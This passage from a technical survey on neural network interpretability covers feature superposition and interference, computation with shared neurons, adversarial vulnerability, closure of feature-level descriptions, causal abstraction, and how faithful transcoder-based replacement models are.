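A language model's layer has thousands of dimensions instead of two. The inner product of two random directions of length one averages zero, and its square averages $1/m$. If $k$ other features are active with value 1 and their overlaps are independent, the squares add up to $k/m$, so the typical interference on a readout is

$$\sqrt{k/m} .$$

With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.11, regardless of how many features are inactive. Choosing the feature directions carefully reduces interference only slightly compared with random directions, because the average squared overlap between $d$ features in $m$ dimensions can't fall below $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$. With ten features per dimension, the typical overlap in the best arrangement is only about 5 percent smaller than in a random one.

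The number of features does matter when a threshold has to separate real readings from false ones. Suppose the layer has 100,000 features and any reading above 0.5 counts as active. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, a reading of an absent feature exceeds 0.5 about three times in a million, or 0.3 false alarms per activation vector. With 200 active features instead of 50, the typical interference doubles to 0.22 and the false alarms rise to about 1,200, so a small change in sparsity can make the readout useless. The threshold also does not reduce the error in readings of active features, which still scatter around the true value by 0.11 or 0.22.

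These figures describe typical inputs, and guaranteeing a bound for every combination of active features is much harder. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues on a single linear readout that must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ for every set of $k$ active features. A width of order $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$ is enough, and the necessary width also grows almost as fast as $k^2$. The typical-case estimate is only $k/\varepsilon^2$, which for 50 active features is about 50 times smaller, ignoring logarithms. Methods from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, can recover the features with a width of about $k \log(d/k)$, but they solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single pass through an MLP doesn't do.

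A real layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own threshold. A residual stream of 4,096 dimensions usually feeds an MLP with 16,384 neurons, so 100,000 features would have to share neurons while the layer computes with them.

### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues showed in a small network that circuits can share neurons. They trained the network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs, which were sparse and could be positive or negative. A separate circuit for each input would need two ReLU neurons, since $|f| = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-f)$, but the trained network used fewer neurons than inputs. In one recurring pattern, a neuron excites both the correct output and an unrelated one. A second neuron pushes the unrelated output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

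Most of the theory concerns Boolean features, which are either on or off. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the standard test case, Universal-AND. There are many Boolean inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and the task is to build a single layer of neurons from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair. With far fewer neurons than pairs, unrelated pairs have to share neurons.

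In the construction from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the neurons that connect to both $i$ and $j$ shows whether those two inputs are both on. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to a tenth of the inputs. About 100 neurons connect to both $i$ and $j$, and each of them outputs 1 when both inputs are on. If $i$ and some third input are on but $j$ is off, about ten of the 100 still fire, and the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. Sparser connections reduce this error but leave fewer neurons to average over.

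For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error $\varepsilon$, the number of neurons needed for all $d(d-1)/2$ pairs grows only as $\log^8 d / \varepsilon^2$, or as about $\sqrt{d} / \varepsilon^2$ if the inputs arrive already in superposition. These rates describe what happens as $d$ becomes very large. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the theorem doesn't suggest a practical design.

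A layer that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, rather than one fixed collection, faces a stricter limit. Adler and Shavit derived it in 2024 by counting the bits needed to specify the list, which the weights must contain. Shi and colleagues report that a network of width $m$, with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ such functions. That is roughly a million for $m = 4096$, ignoring constants. In contrast, a layer of the same width can store exponentially many features in $m$ if the number of active features is fixed. Superposition may therefore let a layer carry far more features than it can compute in a single step.

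Whether such layers can be stacked depends on the error. Readings of 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0 and 1 do little harm once, but a second layer adds its own interference to them. If every error is below one third, two ReLUs can clean up a Boolean value completely:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - \tfrac23)$$

sends everything below 1/3 to 0 and everything above 2/3 to 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* puts a correction layer between successive computing layers, and the correction layer does this kind of rounding with shared neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, the argument (a proof sketch) covers circuits with $n$ gates per layer and at most $k$ active values at a time. A network of width about $n^{2/3}k^2$ and twice the circuit's depth can imitate such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit go further and build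 layers that compute exactly, so that any number of them can be chained with no build-up of error. Their basic construction covers inputs with at most two active features.

So layers can in principle be stacked without the error growing, but this saves neurons only when features are extremely sparse. For $n = 100{,}000$ and $k = 50$, the formula $n^{2/3}k^2$ gives more than five million neurons, many more than the number of gates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the construction saves neurons only when fewer than about seven features are active. Extending Adler and Shavit's construction to $k$ active features introduces a factor of about $k2^k$, which is enormous at $k = 50$. These limits apply to particular constructions, and trained networks may well have found more efficient schemes. The constructions also choose connections or directions at random so that errors tend to average out,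 but a trained network may not have this randomness. Its overlaps are fixed, so the same two features disturb each other in the same way every time they occur together. Rounding also works only when the possible correct values are known, such as 0 and 1, so it can't correct a feature that measures the degree of something rather than its presence.

Evidence that training finds such circuits comes from small networks, and one early claim was later overturned. Shi and colleagues recount that Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features and got a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and drops the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the training target included an extra linear term, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the clean target and found that whether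 the network shared neurons between features depended on the loss. With squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others. With a fourth-power loss, which punishes large errors more severely, it shared neurons, with each feature using 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron contributing to 10 to 12 features. Its outputs were still too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of the correct value of 1.

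### When interference helps

Interference can help the next layer read a feature correctly when features are active together, and words and topics do come in groups. Treating interference as noise to be made small or filtered out, as the discussion has so far, fits features that are active independently of each other. Suppose that two features always occur together with equal values, and that both are represented by the same vector, with squared length one half. Reading either feature then gives exactly its correct value, half from its own signal and half from interference.

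In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed that trained networks exploit this. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. They trained a ReLU autoencoder, like the toy model above, to compress and reconstruct about 1.6 million inputs, each recording which of these words occurred in a stretch of text. They knew the true features because they had chosen them, but the correlations between the features came from real text.

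With 200 dimensions, the directions for words with related meanings clustered together, overlapping more than those for unrelated words. The clusters faded as the number of dimensions rose to 800, but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they tend to occur with. When "December" appears in a text, it therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. If a text mentions all the months, their contributions to the reading for "Christmas" cancel out.

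Weight decay has this effect because filtering out interference takes more weight than using it. A network that reads each feature separately and filters out the rest needs every direction to have a length of about one, so its squared weights add up to about $d$. If the data vary mainly within an $m$-dimensional subspace, the network can reconstruct them by projecting onto that subspace, with squared weights that add up to only $m$. In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a ring, the ReLU network used the circular arrangement when it had fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, it used pairs of opposite directions, which depend on the ReLU to remove interference. With twelve, it stored every feature separately.

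Elhage and colleagues had already trained toy models on correlated features, with a slightly different outcome. Their models tended to make correlated features perpendicular, and placed them close together only when there wasn't room. In both results, a shortage of dimensions pushes correlated features together. The estimate $\sqrt{k/m}$ can therefore be too high or too low for a real layer, since the features most likely to be active together don't overlap randomly. Helpful interference also has a weakness, which is that it relies on the correlations in the training data. A text about December that has nothing to do with Christmas still raises the reading for "Christmas", and the network needs the bias and the ReLU to remove the false signal. The experiments show that this mechanism can produce the clusters and circles that researchers have found in language models, but they used an autoencoder,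 so they don't show that it is the cause in language models.

### Inputs chosen to make interference worse

Random interference partly cancels, but an attacker can choose an input so that it all points the same way. In the toy model, consider a small change to the feature values whose total length is $\eta$. If no directions overlap, it can shift the reading of a feature by at most $\eta$. With overlaps, the attacker can change every feature a little, each with the sign that pushes the target reading the same way, and shift it by

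$$\eta\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} .$$

For evenly spread directions this equals $\eta\sqrt{d/m}$, which is about $1.6\eta$ in the pentagon and more than $3\eta$ with ten features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes the general point that a negative bias protects a readout only while the total interference stays bounded. The usual compressed sensing guarantees hold with high probability under random conditions, but not against an adversary.

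Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with such changes, each a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the models to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80 percent as long as the input.

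*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests the mechanism more directly, in small classifiers that squeeze their input through a narrow layer. In these networks, one can calculate the most damaging small change to an input from the weights. Shi and colleagues report that attacks found by ordinary gradient search pointed in almost the same direction as this change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. As correlations in the data forced independently trained networks into similar arrangements, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5 to 98 percent. When the layer was wide enough for features to have perpendicular directions, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Widening the layer also changes the network's capacity, so this last test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of interference, but together the results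 are good evidence that interference is enough to cause vulnerability in networks of this kind.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. In image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, attacks matched interference more closely as the narrow layer shrank, but this measurement used the final layer's class directions as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples in general. Its evidence from the image network ResNet18 is that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of more robust models more accurately, which could have other causes.

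Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found results that don't fit the simple version of this claim. If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce the number of features it represents per neuron. They estimated that number from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation spreads over its latents. In toy models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition. Under adversarial training, it fell for hard tasks or small networks, as predicted, but for easy tasks in large networks it could rise while the network became more robust. The estimate counts features but doesn't measure how much their directions overlap or whether an attacker can make the overlaps add up. A network could represent more features and still be harder to attack if the features that matter for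 its answer overlapped less with the others. The results therefore count against using the number of features per neuron to gauge vulnerability, but leave open how much interference contributes to adversarial examples in large networks.

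## Is interference by itself a failure of closure?

Interference changes what the next layer computes, but a description in terms of features can include that change, because interference depends only on the feature values and the fixed weights. Whether interference counts as a failure of closure depends on what the description leaves out. No published paper appears to treat interference as a closure problem, so the link rests only on the argument made here. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) is the nearest work, but it looks for closed descriptions of how a network's weights change during training.

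### The parts of a neuron's input

Write the vector that a layer reads as $h = Wf + r$, where $Wf$ adds up the contributions of the listed features and $r$ is the remainder they don't account for. A neuron with weight vector $u$ and bias $b$ then receives

$$u \cdot h + b \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \in S} (u \cdot w_j) f_j}_{\text{intended signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin S} (u \cdot w_j) f_j}_{\text{interference}} \;+\; \underbrace{u \cdot r}_{\text{remainder}} \;+\; b .$$

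Here $S$ is the set of features the neuron is supposed to respond to. A researcher can't read $S$ directly from the weights and has to infer it, for example from which connections help the model's performance. Moving a feature in or out of $S$ relabels a term but doesn't change what the network does.

The remainder $r$ depends on which features are on the list. A feature missing from the list still contributes to $h$, and its whole contribution goes into $r$. A researcher with a complete list can therefore see interference where one with a shorter list sees an unexplained remainder.

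### If the features account for the whole vector

Suppose that $r = 0$ and that we know $f$. Then $h = Wf$, and the MLP adds

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 W f + b_1) + b_2$$

to the stream. The matrix $W_1 W$ already contains every overlap. For example, take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a neuron that reads along the direction of feature 1. Its input is $f_1 - 0.5 f_2 - 0.5 f_3$. When features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, interference cuts the input from 1 to 0.5, but anyone who knows $f$ and the three coefficients predicts 0.5 exactly. Measuring the neuron would add nothing, so the closure gap is zero.

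The prediction still uses the neuron's weights, and writing it in terms of features makes it longer. With 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 neurons, $W_1$ has about 67 million entries, while $W_1 W$ has about 1.6 billion for 100,000 features. The features carry enough information to determine the next state, but this particular law has about 24 times as many entries as the $W_1$ it replaces.

The argument assumes that $f$ is given. In a trained network, a decoder has to recover $f$ from $h$, and the formal criteria require this too, since they define a higher-level variable as a function of the detailed state. Shi and colleagues distinguish four families of decoder, ranging from linear maps to any measurable function. The question about information requires only that some function recover $f$ on the inputs that occur, even if nobody could compute that function in practice. Interference makes $f$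 harder to recover, and any error in the decoded values ends up in the remainder.

### If something is left over

When $r$ isn't zero, two inputs can have the same feature values but different activation vectors. If the next layer responds differently to them, the feature values don't determine its output. *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (2024) describes the same difficulty in physical simulations, where several fine-grid states share one coarse-grid representation that should change differently for each state.

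For a small example, suppose that a feature in the next layer switches on when a neuron's input exceeds 1. The listed features put the input at exactly 1, and the remainder adds either 0.3 or −0.3, with equal probability whatever the features are. One bit of information about the next state is then missing. In general, once we know $f$, learning $h$ is the same as learning $r$, so the one-step closure gap for the next layer's features $f'$ is

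$$I(f';\, h \mid f) = I(f';\, r \mid f).$$

This gap can be zero even when there is a remainder, as long as the remainder has no effect on the next layer's features. An MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any remainder changes some neuron's input. The gap is then zero only if each change either occurs at a neuron that stays off or cancels with others before it reaches any feature.

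A remainder is also harmless if the features predict it. When feature 1 is active alone in the pentagon, the bias lowers its reading from 1 to 0.69, which leaves $r = 0.31\, w_1$. Adding 0.31 back to any lone reading restores the vector exactly. The same correction works when features 1 and 3 are active and the decoder wrongly outputs feature 2 alone, because feature 2 alone could produce the same vector. So a description can predict the next layer perfectly even when it lists the wrong active features.

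Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a remainder $r$ that has no effect on one layer's output stays in the vector unless some layer cancels it. It may still affect a later layer's output, so a zero gap at one step doesn't guarantee a zero gap at the next.

### If the law leaves out the interference

Researchers usually want a law shorter than the full matrix $W_1 W$, one that keeps only the intended connections. Elhage and colleagues imagine a larger network with the same features and no interference, which would follow such a law. When the law is applied to the smaller network, interference appears as prediction error even if $r = 0$. Measuring the neurons could reveal this error but would add nothing that can't be calculated from the features. Restoring the dropped terms removes the error.

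Squared error separates this problem from missing information. Let $g(f)$ be the law's prediction of the next features, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote an average over inputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f' - g(f)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert f' - \mathbb{E}[f' \mid f]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbb{E}[f' \mid f] - g(f)\rVert^2 .$$

The quantity $\mathbb{E}[f' \mid f]$ is the average next state among inputs with the same feature values, and no law that uses only $f$ has a smaller squared error. The first term on the right is therefore the error due to information missing from $f$, and the second is the error added by using a law simpler than the best one.

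Suppose the next value of a feature is $f_1 + 0.1 f_2 + \rho$. Feature 2 is 1 on a fifth of inputs and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is an unpredictable contribution of 0.1 or −0.1 from the remainder. A law that keeps only $f_1$ has a mean squared error of 0.012. Restoring the interference term $0.1 f_2$ lowers it to 0.010, and only information about the remainder can lower it further. In practice, one could tell the two kinds of error apart by comparing inputs with nearly the same feature values. The error from an oversimplified law is about the same on all of them, while the error from missing information varies.

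Closure fails, in the formal sense, when a remainder that the current features don't predict affects the next features. Interference between listed features is better called approximation error. That error could still make a feature-level law pointless if every law accurate enough to be useful turned out to be about as long as the network. The closure criteria don't test how long the law would have to be.

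Interference does break closure for a description that covers only some of the features, such as a diagram of a single circuit. If the description above contained only feature 1, it would lack the information in the term $0.1 f_2$, except to the extent that feature 1 predicts feature 2. A complete set of features can therefore be closed even though small groups of them aren't.

### Applying the criteria to a trained network

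A useless dictionary can easily have a zero closure gap. For example, a dictionary can have two latents for each coordinate $h_i$ of the activation vector, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_i)$. Their difference is $h_i$, so 8,192 latents describe a 4,096-dimensional vector without loss and predict everything that the vector predicts. But about half of them are active on every input, and they are no more meaningful than the original coordinates. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), treats a sparse autoencoder with zero reconstruction error as a one-to-one translation of the activations, which keeps all the original detail, and notes that the error is never zero in practice. A closure result is therefore informative only when reported with a measure of how sparse or simple the description is.

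Training dynamics offer an equally trivial case. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* considers a network with two weights, $a$ and $w$, whose output $u = aw$ should reach 2. During training the output changes at the rate

$$\dot u = -(u - 2)(a^2 + w^2).$$

The output $u$ is 1 both when $a = w = 1$ and when $a = 2$, $w = 0.5$, but it then rises at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so $u$ alone isn't a closed description. Adding $K = a^2 + w^2$ closes it, since $\dot K = -4u(u-2)$. But this replaces two variables with two others, so, as the paper notes, it doesn't reduce the dimension.

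Measuring the gap in bits raises a different problem, because mutual information is uninformative in a deterministic network. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, for networks with strictly monotone nonlinearities such as tanh. A layer can encode its input in arbitrarily small differences between activations. If the inputs are continuous, the mutual information between input and layer is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite set, the mutual information equals their entropy for almost any choice of weights, which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs.

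For closure, this means that a list of feature values identifies each text in a finite collection as long as the list differs from text to text. It then formally predicts every later layer, however poor it is as a description. Rounding the activations doesn't solve the problem, because Goldfeld and colleagues found that the result depends on the size of the rounding step and approaches the full entropy as the steps shrink.

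Adding random noise to the activations makes the quantity finite. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron in small digit-recognition networks. The networks made 50 classification errors on average without noise, 50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, 51 with 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying the activations by random factors also makes it finite, for a wide class of activation functions.

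With noise, however, the gap depends on how much the researcher adds. Suppose that the remainder's contribution to a neuron's input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the added noise has the same standard deviation, the noisy input carries half a bit of information about that contribution. With a tenth as much noise, it carries 3.3 bits, although the remainder hasn't changed. Researchers also can't estimate the gap directly for a residual stream because, according to Goldfeld and colleagues, any good estimator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

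Prediction error is easier to work with, since a tiny remainder normally adds only a tiny error. In a deterministic network, the full vector $h$ determines the next state exactly, so only the predictor that uses features needs training, and the error it can't remove is the gap. The answer still depends on which predictors we allow. Geiger and colleagues report a similar result for probes, models trained to read a property from activations. An arbitrarily powerful probe measures mutual information, while a restricted one measures how much of that information is usable. Testing on new texts also matters, because a flexible predictor could otherwise memorise which text goes with which feature values.

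Each layer has its own gap, averaged over a particular collection of texts. If $r = 0$, the gap is zero for any collection. If $r$ is nonzero but the features predict it, the gap may be zero for encyclopedia articles and positive for computer code. Similarly, whether a weakly lumpable Markov chain remains Markov after its states are lumped can depend on its starting distribution.

Because of attention, the state also spans many positions. With 1,000 tokens and 50 active features at each, it has 50,000 active values. Ignoring normalisation, the score that determines how much one position attends to another is $h_s^{\top} A\, h_t$, where $A$ is a learned matrix. Substituting $h = Wf + r$ gives a sum over pairs of features (2,500 pairs with 50 active features at each position) plus terms that contain a remainder. A remainder at one position can change what another position receives.

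### Predicting and intervening

Closure as measured so far concerns the states that ordinary inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues set a more demanding standard, causal abstraction, which also covers what happens when someone changes a network's internal values. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ a higher-level model of it. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The higher-level model is exact if

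$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

for every intervention $I$ in a chosen set, where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all variables after the intervention. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the higher-level model. An approximate version averages the disagreement over a distribution of interventions.

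One of the paper's examples is a network that sees two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher can run it on an input where only the left pair matches, and replace the activations thought to encode the left result with those from an input whose left pair doesn't match. The answer should change from false to true. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention, and the usual score is the share of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. Because the score compares only outputs, it can't detect a wrong intermediate variable that doesn't affect the output.

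Interference is a bigger problem for intervention than for prediction. Geiger and colleagues require that interventions on separate features give the same result in any order, and features with overlapping directions can violate this requirement. Suppose that two directions of length one have an inner product of 0.1, and that we read each feature as the vector's inner product with its direction. We set a feature by moving the vector along that direction until the reading reaches the target value. Starting from zero, setting feature 1 to 1 and then feature 2 to 1 leaves readings of 1.09 and 1. In the opposite order, the readings are 1 and 1.09. Other linear readouts avoid this problem if the directions are linearly independent, but no set of linear readouts can avoid it when there are more features than dimensions.

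Geiger and colleagues limit the interventions to be tested by leaving the translation undefined for internal values that no input produces. If two inputs produce the same internal values but different values in the higher-level model, the abstraction fails. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a weaker, "input-restricted" form of abstraction, which only has to hold for interventions that can be built up from inputs.

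A law that predicts well on ordinary inputs can be wrong about interventions that produce activations outside their range. Suppose that whenever a latent is active on ordinary text, the remainder also contains a direction $q$, and that a neuron in the next layer responds only to $q$. A law fitted to such text attributes the neuron's response to the latent and predicts it correctly. But if a researcher adds the latent's direction to the activations on a text where the latent was inactive, $q$ stays absent and the neuron doesn't respond. *Software in the natural world* proves that informational and causal closure are equivalent, but the conditional probabilities it compares are defined only for pasts that can occur, so the theorem doesn't cover this edit.

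Successfully controlling a network doesn't establish how it normally works either. Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can act on a part of the activations that has the same value for every possible input. Changing that part may alter the output, although it plays no role in distinguishing inputs. Researchers can check how unusual an edited activation is by comparing it with natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) makes this comparison for three kinds of intervention, including one that adds the difference between the mean activations of two conditions.

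## How well does a network run when features replace its neurons?

Researchers can test a feature-level description directly by replacing a network's MLPs with transcoders and checking whether the network still predicts the same tokens. If it does, the latents and the weights attached to them can stand in for the neurons. A failure is harder to interpret, because the dictionary may have missed some features, or a transcoder's single layer of latents may be too simple to compute the right values.

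### The cross-layer transcoder

The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues work one layer at a time, so each latent helps to predict the output of a single MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each latent write to later layers as well. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The cross-layer transcoder computes

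$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. A latent reads from the stream at one layer only, but it has a separate output direction for that layer and for every later one. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert d_i^\ell\rVert\, z_i^\ell\big),$$

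where $d_i^\ell$ strings together all the output directions of latent $i$. The first term is the reconstruction error, added up over layers. The second is a sparsity penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent costs little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty mostly limits how many latents are active.

Letting each latent write to several layers removes a lot of repetition. Networks often strengthen the same information at one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in the first layer. However, the cross-layer transcoder needs many more weights, and its shortcut may differ from the route the network takes. The design also affects which kind of closure applies. Since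 $\hat y^\ell$ depends on latents from every layer up to $\ell$, the law uses earlier states of the description as well as the current one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. A transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7 percent.

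### The full replacement model

The full replacement model is the original network with $\hat y^\ell$ in place of every MLP output. The attention layers still run with their original weights. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, but here each layer's encoder receives a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers.

With the largest dictionary, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in about 50 percent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, to leave out the easy ones, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. The match improved with more latents, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones. Although the average reconstruction error was only about 11.5 percent, a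 replacement that agrees half the time is still far from a substitute for the network.

Accumulation explains how moderate errors at each layer can do so much damage. Let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the two streams before layer $\ell$, and let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the error that the replaced layer would make on a perfect input. For small errors,

$$e_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\, e_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell ,$$

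where $J_\ell$ describes how the replaced layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The identity matrix $I$ is there because the residual stream carries old errors forward. Suppose that 17 layers each add a fresh error of size 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and the layers don't respond to them, the total is about $\sqrt{17} \approx 4$. If they all point the same way, it is 17, and if each layer also stretches the existing error by 10 percent, it is about 41. Layers can damp errors too, so the reconstruction error at each layer doesn't settle how well the whole model will run.

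*Transcoders* have also replaced all the MLPs in a 410-million-parameter language model that predicts cell types from biological data. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the loss was somewhat higher with transcoders than with the original MLPs, but much lower than with the MLPs removed. The transcoders therefore reproduce some of what the MLPs compute, though a model with no MLPs is a weak baseline.

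### The local replacement model

Because the full replacement model departs so far from the original, Ameisen and colleagues base their analyses on a local version, which they build anew for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and every MLP output. The local model keeps the recorded patterns and factors fixed. At each layer and token position, it also adds an error term, the difference between the recorded output and the transcoder's reconstruction:

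$$\hat y^\ell + (y^\ell - \hat y^\ell) = y^\ell .$$

On that prompt, every activation and every output probability now matches the original. The match can't be used to judge the dictionary, because the equation holds for any $\hat y^\ell$. If every latent were zero, the error term would be the entire MLP output and the match would still be exact. Calculating the error term also requires running the neurons. The local model therefore can't show closure, because it adds back what the latents leave out at every layer.

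In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built a local model of FLUX.1, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and refining it in steps (four here). They replaced 32 MLPs, two in each of the first 16 blocks, with transcoders plus error terms, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged. The local model differs from the original only by rounding errors, which grew steadily from block to block but stayed small. When they made the substitution at the last step, the result had a cosine similarity of 1.0000 with the original. When they made it at the first step, the similarity was 0.985, because the three remaining steps of the unmodified model amplified the rounding errors.

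The local model gives a readable account of one computation. With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the latents' thresholds, so the input to any latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings (the vectors the tokens start with) and error terms, plus constants. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a graph that ends at the predicted token. Each error term appears as a node with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so an explanation can't be traced back past it.

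On some prompts, the graph can trace the model's output back only a short way. In one case, the model refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the latents behind the refusal got their input. The transcoder was probably trained on little text of this kind.

### Replacement and completeness scores

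Two scores measure how much of such a graph runs through error nodes. Both begin by taking the absolute value of every connection and rescaling, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. The total influence of one node on another, along paths of any length, is then an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Every path traced backwards from the output ends at a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from embeddings, so it counts only paths that run entirely through latents between the embedding and the output. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error nodes.

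Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one latent and 20 percent from an error node. Suppose also that the latent gets 80 percent of its input from an embedding and 20 percent from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Longer chains lower the replacement score further.

In an example graph for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs explain each step almost equally well, so the difference in replacement must come mainly from the length of the paths. A two-step path at 0.80 per step would score 0.64, and a four-step path at 0.78 would score 0.37. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer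 ones. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage in replacement may therefore reflect shorter explanations, which aren't necessarily closer to what the network does.

The scores also weigh connections by size regardless of sign, so two large error nodes greatly lower a graph's scores even if their effects cancel.

### Perturbing both models

A local model that matches the original network by construction can still mispredict the effects of a change. Its error terms are constants, but in the original network, changing the residual stream would also change the part that the latents miss. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

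In one of several tests, they switched off individual latents on 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later latents changed in the original model. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph (1 would mean the same order throughout). This is good evidence that the graphs identify connections that matter, but it is weaker than the correlation suggests because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another follows almost automatically from how they make the change, as they acknowledge. Only the indirect effects, through latents in between, really test the graph.

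A more general experiment made the same change to the stream in both models and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 differ by exactly 0.4 on this measure, so at this layer the local model seems to get the size of the effect roughly right and its direction less so. The disagreement grew over further layers. Directions drifted apart gradually, but sizes could become badly wrong, and larger dictionaries made this worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is that the local model freezes normalisation, which in the original network rescales the stream after a perturbation.

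Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but respond to changes no better, or even a little worse. If the latents were converging on the network's own variables, we would expect both to improve. Frozen normalisation may explain the sizes of the responses, but their directions also agreed slightly less for the largest dictionaries.

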